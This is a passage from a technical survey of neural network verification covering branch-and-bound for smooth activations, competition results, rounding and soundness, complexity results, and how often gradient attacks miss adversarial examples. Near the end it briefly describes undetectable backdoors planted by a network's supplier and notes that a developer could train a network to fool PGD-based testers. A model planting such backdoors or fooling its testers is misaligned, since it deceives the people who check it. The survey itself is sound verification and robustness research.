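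The best neuron to split is the one whose split raises the lower bound the most, but running a full backward pass for every candidate would take too long. GenBaB instead estimates the new bound using linear bounds stored from the initial run, which bound each neuron's input in terms of the network's input. For each candidate, it recalculates only the lines of the functions that the neuron feeds into, then uses the stored bounds to express the result directly in terms of the network's input. BaBSR, an earlier rule for ReLU networks, saves time by dropping the linear terms before they reach the input, which makes its estimates less accurate.

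This approach also covers functions of several variables. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, the same value can enter both a tanh and a product, so splitting its range tightens the bounds on both. For products, GenBaB starts from the two lower planes of the McCormick relaxation. Any weighted average of these planes is also a valid lower bound, so the verifier can optimize the weight just as it optimizes a tangent point.

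### What GenBaB could prove

The main tests used CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, and networks that Shi and colleagues had trained adversarially. For each network, they removed the images that CROWN could verify or PGD could attack, and kept 100 of the rest. In the table, "4 × 100" means four layers with 100 neurons each. The last column counts the images GenBaB had not verified within 300 seconds.

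| Network | Verified without splitting | Verified by GenBaB | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 | 42 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 24 | 76 |
| tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 | 51 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 | 90 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 22 | 78 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 | 18 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 61 |

PRIMA, an earlier verifier that doesn't split, verified none of the images on the sigmoid and tanh networks and doesn't support the other two activations. Splitting helped on every network, but much less on wide or deep ones.

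The choice of neuron mattered more than the choice of split point. On the smaller sine network, splitting at midpoints with a generalized BaBSR rule verified 9 images. GenBaB's rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and its table of split points raised it to 60. On the larger GELU network, the simple version and the full method each verified 39 images.

Splitting let GenBaB verify more images on six of eight sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits, all taken from earlier studies. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB verified 71 of the first 100 test images. VeriNet, an earlier tool that also splits smooth neurons, verified 65, and PRIMA verified 53. The upper bound, computed with PGD, was 93. On a tanh network of the same size, GenBaB verified 65 images with or without splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose there,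 possibly because the network was not trained to be robust.

Almost all of GenBaB's gains on networks with attention could be had by splitting only ReLU neurons. On four small vision transformers, GenBaB verified 49, 72, 65 and 56 images, compared with 1, 3, 11 and 7 without splitting. DeepT, a specialized verifier for transformers, verified at most one image per network. Splitting only the ReLU neurons in the transformers' feed-forward layers verified 47, 70, 63 and 55 images, so splitting the products, exponentials and other smooth functions as well added only one or two per network. A transformer with GELU has no ReLU neurons to split, so these tests give little evidence of how well GenBaB would work on one.

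The gains from splitting were also small on LSTMs. GenBaB verified 84 images on the digit network, compared with 82 without splitting and 63 for PROVER, a specialized tool for recurrent networks. It verified 20 and 14 of 100 images on two LSTMs for CIFAR-10.

The clearest success came on a benchmark from power grid planning, which checks whether a network's plan satisfies the physical constraints, which involve sines, sigmoids and products. PGD found a violation in one of the 23 cases, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, GenBaB proved only 16.

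### The 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points on the 24 benchmarks of the regular track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,279. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools again combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound.

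A tool's score on each benchmark is relative to the best tool's result, so a high score doesn't mean the tool solved nearly every instance. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, finding 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that computes similar bounds but never splits, found 544 proofs, though it had results on only 17 benchmarks.

Six of the benchmarks are relevant to smooth networks:

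| Benchmark | Smooth functions | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | softmax, products | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Distribution shift | sigmoid | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 |
| Power grid | sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 |
| Database and streaming systems | sigmoid | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 |
| Object detection | sigmoid | 22,000–37 million | 1–308 | 72 |
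| Image generation | attention, in some of the networks | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 |

On image generation, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of 21 instances, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. PyRAT solved 19 and NeuralSAT 16. On the other five benchmarks together, α,β-CROWN solved at least 489 of 607 instances, or about 80%. This bound comes from its totals for the whole regular track, where it left 209 instances unsolved, at least 91 of them in benchmarks outside these five.

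These networks typically combine smooth functions with ReLU. The organizers' overview lists no tanh or GELU image classifier, so the competition doesn't test the kind of network for which GenBaB left the most images unresolved.

### Better branching and systems with feedback

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, choose a split by simulating two successive splits for each promising neuron. They do this only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems. In the verifier Marabou, they count how many other neurons each simulated split settles and prefer splits that settle similar numbers on both sides. A split that settles five neurons on each side scores 2.3, and one that settles nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. Lookahead increased the number of solved instances by up to 57%.

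Davis and colleagues split only ReLU neurons. Counting settled neurons has no direct equivalent for tanh, because a tanh neuron never becomes exactly linear. Their version for α,β-CROWN instead scores how much the bounds improve, which could also work for smooth neurons.

α,β-CROWN gained another improvement in 2025 that cuts away parts of a subproblem already proven safe and tightens the neurons' ranges. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, this reduced both the problem size and the running time by more than half when the verifier checked the stability of neural controllers.

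A controller's output changes the state of the system, which becomes the controller's next input. To verify such a system over many steps, *Closing the Loop* links copies of the controller and the physics into one graph and applies linear bounds to the whole graph. Earlier tools either analyzed the two separately, which loses the connection between them, or encoded both as a MILP, which does not scale to large networks.

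The new method encloses each physical function between values L and U on a grid of points. For any slope a, the line a·x + b is a valid lower bound if b is the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over the grid points p. The verifier can therefore optimize the slope, just as α-CROWN optimizes a tangent point. If the bounds are too loose, the algorithm, CLIPPER, either splits a neuron or divides the grid. *Closing the Loop* reports significant improvements over earlier tools.

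### Compared with models in use

GenBaB's widest feed-forward networks have about 2 million parameters, far more than the smooth networks that general global solvers have handled. At that size, GenBaB left most images unresolved, even at a budget of 1/255. The attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, almost eight times as large.

The gap to practical models is much wider for attention. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalization with the simpler batch normalization. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, has almost 9 million times as many.

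The difficulty depends on how many inputs can vary as well as on the number of parameters. The image generation networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier can split the input space directly. It can't do this when an attacker can change every pixel or every token.

### What rounding does to a guarantee

The backward pass proves a statement about real numbers, but computers round. The verifier rounds its own calculations, so it may compute a lower bound of 10⁻⁷ when the true bound is just below zero. The deployed network also rounds, so even a flawless proof about the exact network does not strictly apply to the outputs a computer produces.

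The order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equals 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 10⁸. Two devices that add the same numbers in a different order can compute different values for the same neuron. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this by constructing networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers it tested were vulnerable.

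A verifier can close the first gap by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding errors never make a bound too tight. PyRAT is sound in this sense when it runs on a CPU. Closing the second gap requires modeling how the deployed network rounds, including the order in which it adds numbers.

Ordinary networks can run into rounding problems too. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. Under the second rule, 51 "no attack" answers from NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT changed from correct to incorrect. So did 382 from SobolBox, though it infers safety from samples and does not claim to prove it. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect answers under either rule.

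The organizers responded with the stricter rules for 2026 described earlier. Ladner and colleagues explain that a network that is safe under the original specification may be unsafe under one relaxed by a tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. The organizers now check every counterexample with a fixed version of the same software on a CPU. They say this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases, because the reference calculation also rounds.

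Rounding matters mainly when the lowest margin is extremely close to zero. In the two-neuron example with a budget of 0.95, the lowest margin is 0.0039, tens of thousands of times larger than a typical 32-bit rounding error for numbers of this size. A user can guard against small rounding errors by requiring a lower bound somewhat above zero, but this doesn't protect against a network designed to amplify them.

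Software bugs can cause larger errors. For one nine-layer sigmoid network, the published results of an earlier version of Marabou listed 96 of 100 images as verified. Shi and colleagues found that PGD had succeeded on eight of the 100, so at most 92 could be verified and at least four of the claimed proofs were wrong.

Benchmarks that exclude every image with a known attack, as the vision transformer benchmark does, cannot reveal when a verifier claims a false proof. To catch these errors, SoundnessBench uses networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. Every instance in its 2025 version had one, so any claimed proof meant the verifier had a bug.

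The organizers want tools to eventually supply a proof with every "no attack" answer, so that a separate program can check it. This would catch a faulty verifier, but the proof would still apply only to the network computed in exact arithmetic, unless it also accounted for rounding in the deployed network.

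## How hard the exact problem is in the worst case

Every exhaustive method described so far becomes slow as networks grow. For some problems, complexity theory can show that no better solver would remove this slowdown, because its results cover all possible algorithms. For ReLU networks, it shows that no algorithm can always be fast unless a widely held conjecture is false. For smooth networks, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always give an exact answer.

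### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether any input within the budget has a negative margin. Four terms describe how hard such a question is:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Linear programming is in P.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time.
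- ∃ℝ contains the problems that translate into asking whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. It includes all of NP, because an equation such as x(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1. Certificates are harder to write down than in NP, since a solution can be irrational, as with x² = 2.
- A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, however long it takes. Everything in P, NP and ∃ℝ is decidable. Whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop is not.

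A classic NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause must be true. Checking one choice of values is easy, but 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ choices. Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has ruled it out.

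### A logic problem inside a ReLU network

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presented a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, based on translating 3-SAT formulas into networks. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found gaps in the proof and repaired them with a construction that needs only one hidden layer. With small changes, this construction becomes an ordinary attack.

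Each variable gets an input xᵢ between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clean input has every xᵢ at ½, and the ℓ∞ budget is ½, so the attacker can reach the whole box. The margin is

m(x) = Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) + Σ_c max(0, 1 − s_c(x)) − ½

where s_c(x) adds up the three entries of clause c, counting xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. The first sum is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, the second sum counts the false clauses. A ReLU network can compute this margin because min(x, 1 − x) equals ½ − max(0, ½ − x) − max(0, x − ½).

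The formula above gives a network with four inputs and 11 ReLUs, two for each variable and one for each clause. The margin at the clean input is 1.5. Setting B and C to 1 and the other inputs to 0 satisfies every clause and lowers the margin to −0.5, so this input is an attack. Setting A and C to 1 and the others to 0 makes the second clause false and gives a margin of 0.5.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, inputs between 0 and 1 don't give an attack either. If we round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, at least one clause is false. Each entry of that clause then equals its variable's term in the first sum. The first sum therefore adds back whatever the entries subtract from the clause's penalty, and the margin is at least ½. So the network has an attack exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and an algorithm that could always decide in polynomial time whether an attack exists would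 also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

To be NP-complete, the problem must also be in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the adversarial input itself as the certificate, but they did not show that an input with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which of its two linear pieces each ReLU is on. Fixing that list leaves a linear program, whose solution is an adversarial input of polynomial length. The same argument shows that the problem is in P if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

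Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when every weight and bias is either zero, a single fixed negative value or a single fixed positive value.

The complementary problem, proving that no attack exists, is co-NP-complete. In such problems, "no" answers have short certificates. Here, "no" means the network is not safe, and the certificate is an adversarial input. Unless NP and co-NP are equal, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system. This limits the competition organizers' plan to demand a checkable proof with every "no attack" answer, since some of those proofs could be enormous.

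### How the activation changes the class

*Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) classifies the problem by activation function. The network's inputs and outputs must satisfy linear inequalities, as in an attack with an ℓ∞ budget.

| Activation | Difficulty of deciding whether a suitable input exists |
|---|---|
| Identity only | in P |
| Piecewise-linear but not linear, such as ReLU | NP-complete |
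| Any nonlinear polynomial, such as z² | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Exponential and various sigmoidal functions | ∃ℝ-hard |

The row for the identity activation follows from linear programming. A network with activation z² can multiply, because a product can be written as a difference of two squares, as shown earlier. It can therefore evaluate any polynomial, and constraints on its outputs can express any system of polynomial equations.

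The last row gives only a lower bound. "∃ℝ-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in ∃ℝ, and an exponential may put the problem outside that class. Even checking a single input can be difficult. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that an ordinary computer cannot calculate certain sigmoidal functions exactly, so it may be impossible to tell which of two very close outputs is larger.

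Uncertain weights have a similar effect to curved activations. In an attack, the weights are constants, so they only multiply unknown values by known numbers. If the weights can vary too, perhaps because of faulty memory or analog hardware, each layer contains products of two unknowns. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that verification is then ∃ℝ-complete, even if every activation is the identity and each weight can vary only within a very narrow range.

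### Tarski's problem

Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical terms such as "for all" and "there exists". He then asked whether an algorithm could still do this if the statements can also use the exponential function. The question has been open since the 1950s. There is reason to doubt it, because the theory becomes undecidable when the sine function and the constants π and log 2 are also added.

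Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that exact verification of smooth networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Their theorem covers networks that can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is log(1 + max(0, z)).

One direction is a direct translation that Ivanov and colleagues had already used for sigmoid networks. A sigmoid neuron y = σ(z) becomes the equation

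(eᶻ + 1) · y = eᶻ

and tanh has a similar equation. The whole attack is then a statement of the form "there exist real numbers such that …", which an algorithm for Tarski's problem could decide.

The other direction has to express multiplication and exponentials using only neurons and weighted sums. It takes three steps:

1. Build the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1, log x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + log(1 + x). At x = 0.5, for example, the terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931. A query obtains σ⁻¹(x) by introducing an unknown a and requiring σ(a) = x, and tanh⁻¹(x) in the same way. NLReLU supplies the last term, and also gives log x directly for x ≥ 1.
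2. Build multiplication. For positive a and b, the product c is the number for which log c = log a + log b. Separate cases handle zero and negative numbers.
3. Build the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Its value y is the number for which log y · (1 + x²) = 1.

The third function is enough because Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for statements with this function would yield one for statements with the full exponential. They also showed how to rewrite any such statement in the form "there exist real numbers such that …", which is the form of a verification query. A verifier that always stopped with the right answer would therefore settle Tarski's question.

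The proof of the second direction requires NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues left removing this requirement to future work. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, their proof shows that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but it does not establish the converse.

Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture concerns complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no weighted sum of them with rational weights is zero unless all the weights are zero. It states that among the 2n numbers

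z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ

at least n are algebraically independent, so no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients relates those n numbers to one another. With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e, for example, it implies that no such polynomial relates e and eᵉ. Roughly speaking, exponentials satisfy only the algebraic equations that the usual rules for exponents force on them. If this is true, a known list of axioms settles every statement in Tarski's problem, and an algorithm that searches through all possible proofs eventually finds the answer. If the conjecture is false, Tarski's question remains open.

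Both problems were still unsolved in autumn 2026. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (van Vliet, 2026), a thesis from September, describes Tarski's question as unsolved. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026), from October, still states Schanuel's as a conjecture.

### What a tolerance changes

When the attack budget is bounded, the problem risks being undecidable only because the lowest margin could be exactly zero. If the lowest margin is negative, a fine enough search finds an attack. If it is positive, branch-and-bound eventually proves this, provided its bounds become exact as the boxes shrink.

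A network with one sigmoid neuron and one tanh neuron shows what can go wrong at zero. Let its margin be

m(x) = σ(x) − ½ tanh(x/2) − ½

This is zero for every x, because the sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh. Numerical lower bounds approach zero but stay slightly below it, so a search that relies on them never ends. One line of algebra is enough to prove this example, but nobody has proved that an algorithm can recognize every such coincidence.

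Bournez and colleagues avoid the problem with a tolerance δ. In terms of the margin, the algorithm must answer "yes" if the lowest margin is at most δ and "no" if it is above 2δ. The inputs are promised to have no lowest margin between the two. They prove that this version is NP-complete for networks with at most six neurons in each hidden layer. The theorem covers tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU, softplus and most other common activations, but not softmax or attention. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result of this kind that doesn't limit the width.

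The tolerance makes certificates possible again. The certificate can be an input rounded to finitely many digits, and a computer can calculate its output to within δ/4. If the calculated margin is at most 1.5δ, the answer is "yes". Rounding cannot lead to a wrong answer, because a true margin of at most δ gives a calculated margin of at most 1.25δ, and a true margin above 2δ gives one above 1.75δ. Errors can grow from layer to layer, but controlling them takes only polynomially many extra digits.

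The tolerance doesn't remove the exponential worst case, because the lowest margins in the hard instances are not close to zero. In the 3-SAT network above, the lowest margin is −½ if the formula is satisfiable and at least ½ if it is not. We can make this network smooth by replacing each ReLU with log(1 + eᵏᶻ)/k, a rescaled softplus that differs from ReLU by at most 0.693/k. With 11 neurons and k = 22, the margin changes by at most 0.35. The smooth network therefore still has an attack exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and its lowest margin is never within 0.15 of zero. For a network with N neurons, k = 2N works in the same way.

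Bournez and colleagues start from ReLU networks of width 4, for which they prove that exact verification is NP-complete. They then approximate these networks with smooth ones, using a construction that works for many activations. Four neurons in each layer carry the current values forward, while two more approximate one ReLU at a time. The total error stays below a quarter of the original tolerance.

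The same work shows that feedback can make questions about even ReLU networks undecidable. It studies a network of width 4 that repeatedly receives its own output as input, much as a controller acts on a system over many steps. Deciding whether the network ever reaches a given region is NP-complete if the number of steps is part of the problem and no larger than the problem's size. With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, because such a network can simulate any computer program.

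### Searching without reading the weights

NP-completeness rules out fast algorithms only if P and NP differ. Yurii Nesterov's textbook on convex optimization gives a lower bound that doesn't need this assumption and applies to methods that run the network without reading its weights.

Suppose the allowed inputs form the box [0,1]ⁿ, and the margin changes by at most L times the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs. In the worst case, finding the lowest margin to within δ then takes about

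(L / 2δ)ⁿ

evaluations. To see why, divide the box into that many cells, each with sides of length 2δ/L. Suppose that every input the method tries has the same margin. If the method has made fewer evaluations than there are cells, at least one cell contains no tried input. The margin could drop by δ at the center of that cell and return to its usual value at the edges without exceeding the limit L. The method would have received exactly the same results with or without this dip. Gradients don't help, because they are zero at every tried input in both cases.

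With L = 2, δ = 0.01 and ten inputs, the bound is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰ evaluations. At a million evaluations per second, this would take about three million years. A computer 10,000 times as fast could handle only two more inputs in the same time.

A small budget helps a lot when there are few inputs. If each input can change by at most 0.01 in either direction, the box has sides of 0.02, and the bound for ten inputs falls to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, the bound is still 2⁷⁸⁴.

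This bound applies to multi-start with a gray-box solver, but not to verifiers or global solvers, because they use the network's formula. A ReLU network with a few neurons per input can compute the hidden dip, and anyone who reads its weights can see where the dip is.

### Trained networks and the worst case

These theorems show that no fast method works on every network, assuming that P and NP differ. They don't show that a particular trained network is hard. Training does not normally produce logic formulas, and several kinds of structure make the exact problem easier:

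- **Few inputs.** For a fixed number of inputs, the bound (L/2δ)ⁿ is only a power of L/δ. ReLU networks with one hidden layer allow an exact search. For a network with 32 ReLUs and three inputs, Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, found the highest output over a box by checking the 8,436 points where three boundaries can meet.
- **Few undecided neurons.** Only the ReLUs that can switch within the budget add choices. Even the 121 or so in Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifier allow 2¹²¹ combinations, so good bounds have to rule out most of them.
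- **Limited change within the budget.** If L times the budget is smaller than the margin at the clean input, one evaluation proves that no attack exists. In the two-neuron example, L is 10 and the clean margin is 2.457, which rules out any attack within 0.245. Low enough curvature also makes the problem easy, as described earlier.

One might also expect random weights to make the problem easier, because the 3-SAT networks depend on carefully chosen numbers and a little noise could spoil the construction. Noise of this kind explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

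Soltanalian shows that random noise doesn't make exact ReLU verification easy on average. The proof takes a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and bias. If a verifier always gave the right answer, and its average running time over the noise was polynomial for every original network, then every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time randomized algorithm with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider that very unlikely.

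The proof uses 3-SAT formulas for which either all clauses can be true at once or every assignment makes at least a tenth of them false. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The gap between the network's highest outputs in the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The effect of the noise grows at the same rate but is smaller, so it rarely changes the answer. With 64 clauses, the chance that it does is below 0.04%. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

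The problem is NP-complete in general, but it is often manageable on the benchmarks. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved about 94% of the instances. On the larger smooth image classifiers, however, GenBaB left most images unresolved within its time limit, though a faster method might resolve them.

Bournez and colleagues note that the difficulty in their theorems grows with depth rather than width, which fits the experience that depth is the main factor in how much computation exact verification takes. They add that a worst-case analysis cannot by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. They suggest studying how the difficulty depends on the number of neurons that can switch, since this number determines the amount of computation in practice. Their construction multiplies some values by 4 at each step, and they expect networks that never increase the distance between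 two inputs to be easier to verify when run in a loop.

Someone who controls the training can also deliberately make a network hard to check. Wurm's 2026 paper describes a result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues on backdoors, hidden weaknesses that the network's supplier can exploit later. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. A user who did not train the network therefore cannot assume that its structure is as favorable as an ordinary trained network's.

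## How many attacks local search misses

If a local solver nearly always finds an attack when one exists, an attacker rarely needs an exhaustive search. The available counts are mixed. On small ReLU classifiers for handwritten digits, projected gradient descent (PGD) missed 11% to 43% of the images that an exact method could attack. In a much smaller test, a nonlinear solver missed one of 27 attacks, then found it after one restart. The evidence for smooth networks is only partial.

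### When a miss becomes visible

When local search finds no attack, the input may be safe or the search may have missed one, and a miss only shows up if another method finds the attack. Ladner and colleagues note that even the organizers of the verification competition generally don't know an instance's correct answer in advance. Exact methods finish mostly on small networks, and most of those use ReLU. The best measurements of how many attacks local search misses therefore come from networks that an attacker could search exhaustively anyway.

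One way to measure misses is to fix a budget and count the vulnerable inputs on which the local search fails. Another is to compare the distance of the attack it finds with the proven minimum. If the search finds an attack at a distance of 0.042 and the nearest one is at 0.038, its verdict is wrong only for budgets between those two values. Such gaps cause more misses when more inputs have their nearest attack just within the budget.

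### Exact counts on digit classifiers

Tjeng and colleagues ran both PGD and their MILP verifier on the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. For five combinations of network and ℓ∞ budget, the verifier settled every image. Their published error rates include images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Subtracting those leaves the following counts:

| ReLU network | Budget | Images with an attack | Found by PGD | Missed by PGD |
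|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 27 (11%) |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 572 | 501 | 71 (12%) |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 114 (18%) |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 309 (21%) |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 976 (43%) |

The four convolutional networks have the same architecture, but each was trained to resist attacks of the size shown. The MILP verifier also found an attack on every image where PGD had found one. On two classifiers of small color photographs, the verifier ran out of time on some images, but it found 161 attacks that PGD had missed on one network (15% of the attacks it found there) and 77 on the other (18%).

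An attacker who can choose among many images can tolerate such a miss rate and move on to the next image, but a tester who relies on PGD alone will overestimate the network's robustness. At a budget of 0.4, the tester would conclude that the network is robust on 60.8% of the test images, while the true figure is 51.0%.

Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was very successful when the nearest attack was much closer than the budget allowed, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the budget. They attribute this to the share of starting points that lead to an attack, which tends to be larger when the nearest attack is close, though not always. In the two-neuron example with a budget of 0.96, attacks fill only 0.5% of the allowed interval, but about 45% of starting points lead to one.

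This analysis used a single random start per image, so it shows how often one search fails, not how often an attacker who tries many starts would fail. It also suggests that a developer could fool testers by training a network so that many of its nearest attacks lie just inside the budget. Testing with PGD would then make the network look more robust than it is.

### Distance to the nearest attack

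Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the gap between the distance a gradient attack finds and the true minimum, using a digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons. They tried to get each of ten images classified as each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient method, found a first adversarial example. The verifier Reluplex then searched for closer ones by bisection until it had located the minimum distance to within 0.001.

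For ℓ∞ distances on the ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches, and the average distance fell from 0.042 to 0.038. On an adversarially trained version, Reluplex finished 81, and the average fell from 0.211 to 0.193. The average improvement was about 12% on both networks, which Carlini and colleagues take as evidence that iterative gradient attacks are close to optimal. We don't know whether the same holds for the 52 searches on the ordinary network that ran out of time.

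In many cases the gap was much larger than the average, with the nearest attack 30% or 40% closer than the one the gradient method had found. These failures also tended to occur together, so the nine target classes do not give the gradient method nine independent chances to find a close attack. For a handwritten 9 on the adversarially trained network, the improvement ranged from 21% to 47% across the wrong digits. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at the original image pointed away from the nearest attack for most of the wrong digits.

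Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent reached the nearest attack if it started with one small step toward it. An attacker who doesn't already know that attack can take only random steps before the descent, and these did not help much.

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, made a similar comparison for ℓ₂ distances, using 50 digit images and two small networks. The table shows how far each attack's distance was above the proven minimum:

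| Attack | One hidden layer: average (worst) | Two hidden layers: average (worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% (45%) | 7% (45%) |
| L-BFGS | 27% (129%) | 2% (35%) |
| DeepFool | 12% (61%) | 14% (60%) |

DeepFool is a fast attack that repeatedly linearizes the classifier. No attack was best on both networks. Even the best attack on each network came close to the minimum distance for only about 70% of the images.

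Croce and Hein's own attack reached the minimum on all 50 images for both networks, without an exhaustive search. A ReLU network is affine on each of its regions, so the nearest attack within a region solves a convex quadratic program. The method uses this fact, starting from DeepFool's result and sampling at most 1,531 regions around the best attacks found so far. It took about two seconds per image on one network and less than half a second on the other. On these networks, a better search method was therefore enough to close the gap without a proof that the attacks were minimal. A tanh network has no affine regions, so the method can't be used on one.

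### One ReLU attack, solved as an NLP and as a MILP

A ReLU neuron can also be written for a nonlinear solver, without a binary variable. If z is the neuron's input and y its output, the complementarity formulation adds a slack s and requires

- y − s = z
- y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- ys ≤ 0

The last two lines force at least one of y and s to be zero. If s = 0, the output equals the input, and if y = 0, the input is zero or negative. The formulation is exact, but the product ys makes it non-convex, so a solver such as IPOPT can guarantee only a local solution.

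Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) prove in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* that, under mild conditions, this formulation has the same stationary points as the one that treats the network as a single function. It therefore doesn't remove any poor local minima. It can still help the solver, because the kinks of ReLU no longer appear inside a function that the solver treats as smooth.

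They tested this on ten digit classifiers. For each one, they took 100 images and searched for the closest image that the network would confidently classify as a zero. Because they used the ℓ₂ norm, the exact model was a mixed-integer quadratic program. They gave it to CPLEX, a commercial solver, with a limit of one hour per image. A selection of the results:

| Hidden neurons | CPLEX: average time | CPLEX: proven optimal | CPLEX: average objective | IPOPT: average time | IPOPT: average objective |
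|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 s | 100 | 1.79 | 0.3 s | 1.80 |
| 40 | 77 s | 100 | 1.75 | 1.5 s | 1.77 |
| 20 + 20 | 106 s | 100 | 1.20 | 0.8 s | 1.22 |
| 100 | 3,078 s | 16 | 2.16 | 23 s | 2.18 |
| 40 + 40 | 3,100 s | 16 | 1.90 | 4.4 s | 1.77 |
| 100 + 100 | 3,600 s | 0 | 54.83 | 57 s | 1.78 |

In the first three rows, IPOPT's average objective is less than 2% above the true optimum. The objective is probably the squared distance, since one average is 54.83 and two images with 784 pixels can be at most 28 apart. The gap in distance would then be less than 1%. CPLEX is an exact method, but it guarantees the best attack only if it finishes in time. On the three largest networks, it found the best attack in only 13 of 300 cases.

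IPOPT did worse when Yang and colleagues gave it the ReLU network as a single function. In about 5% of cases it found no attack better than its starting point, even though every image had one. They attribute this to ReLU's kinks and suggest that a smooth activation such as swish (also called SiLU) could fix it.

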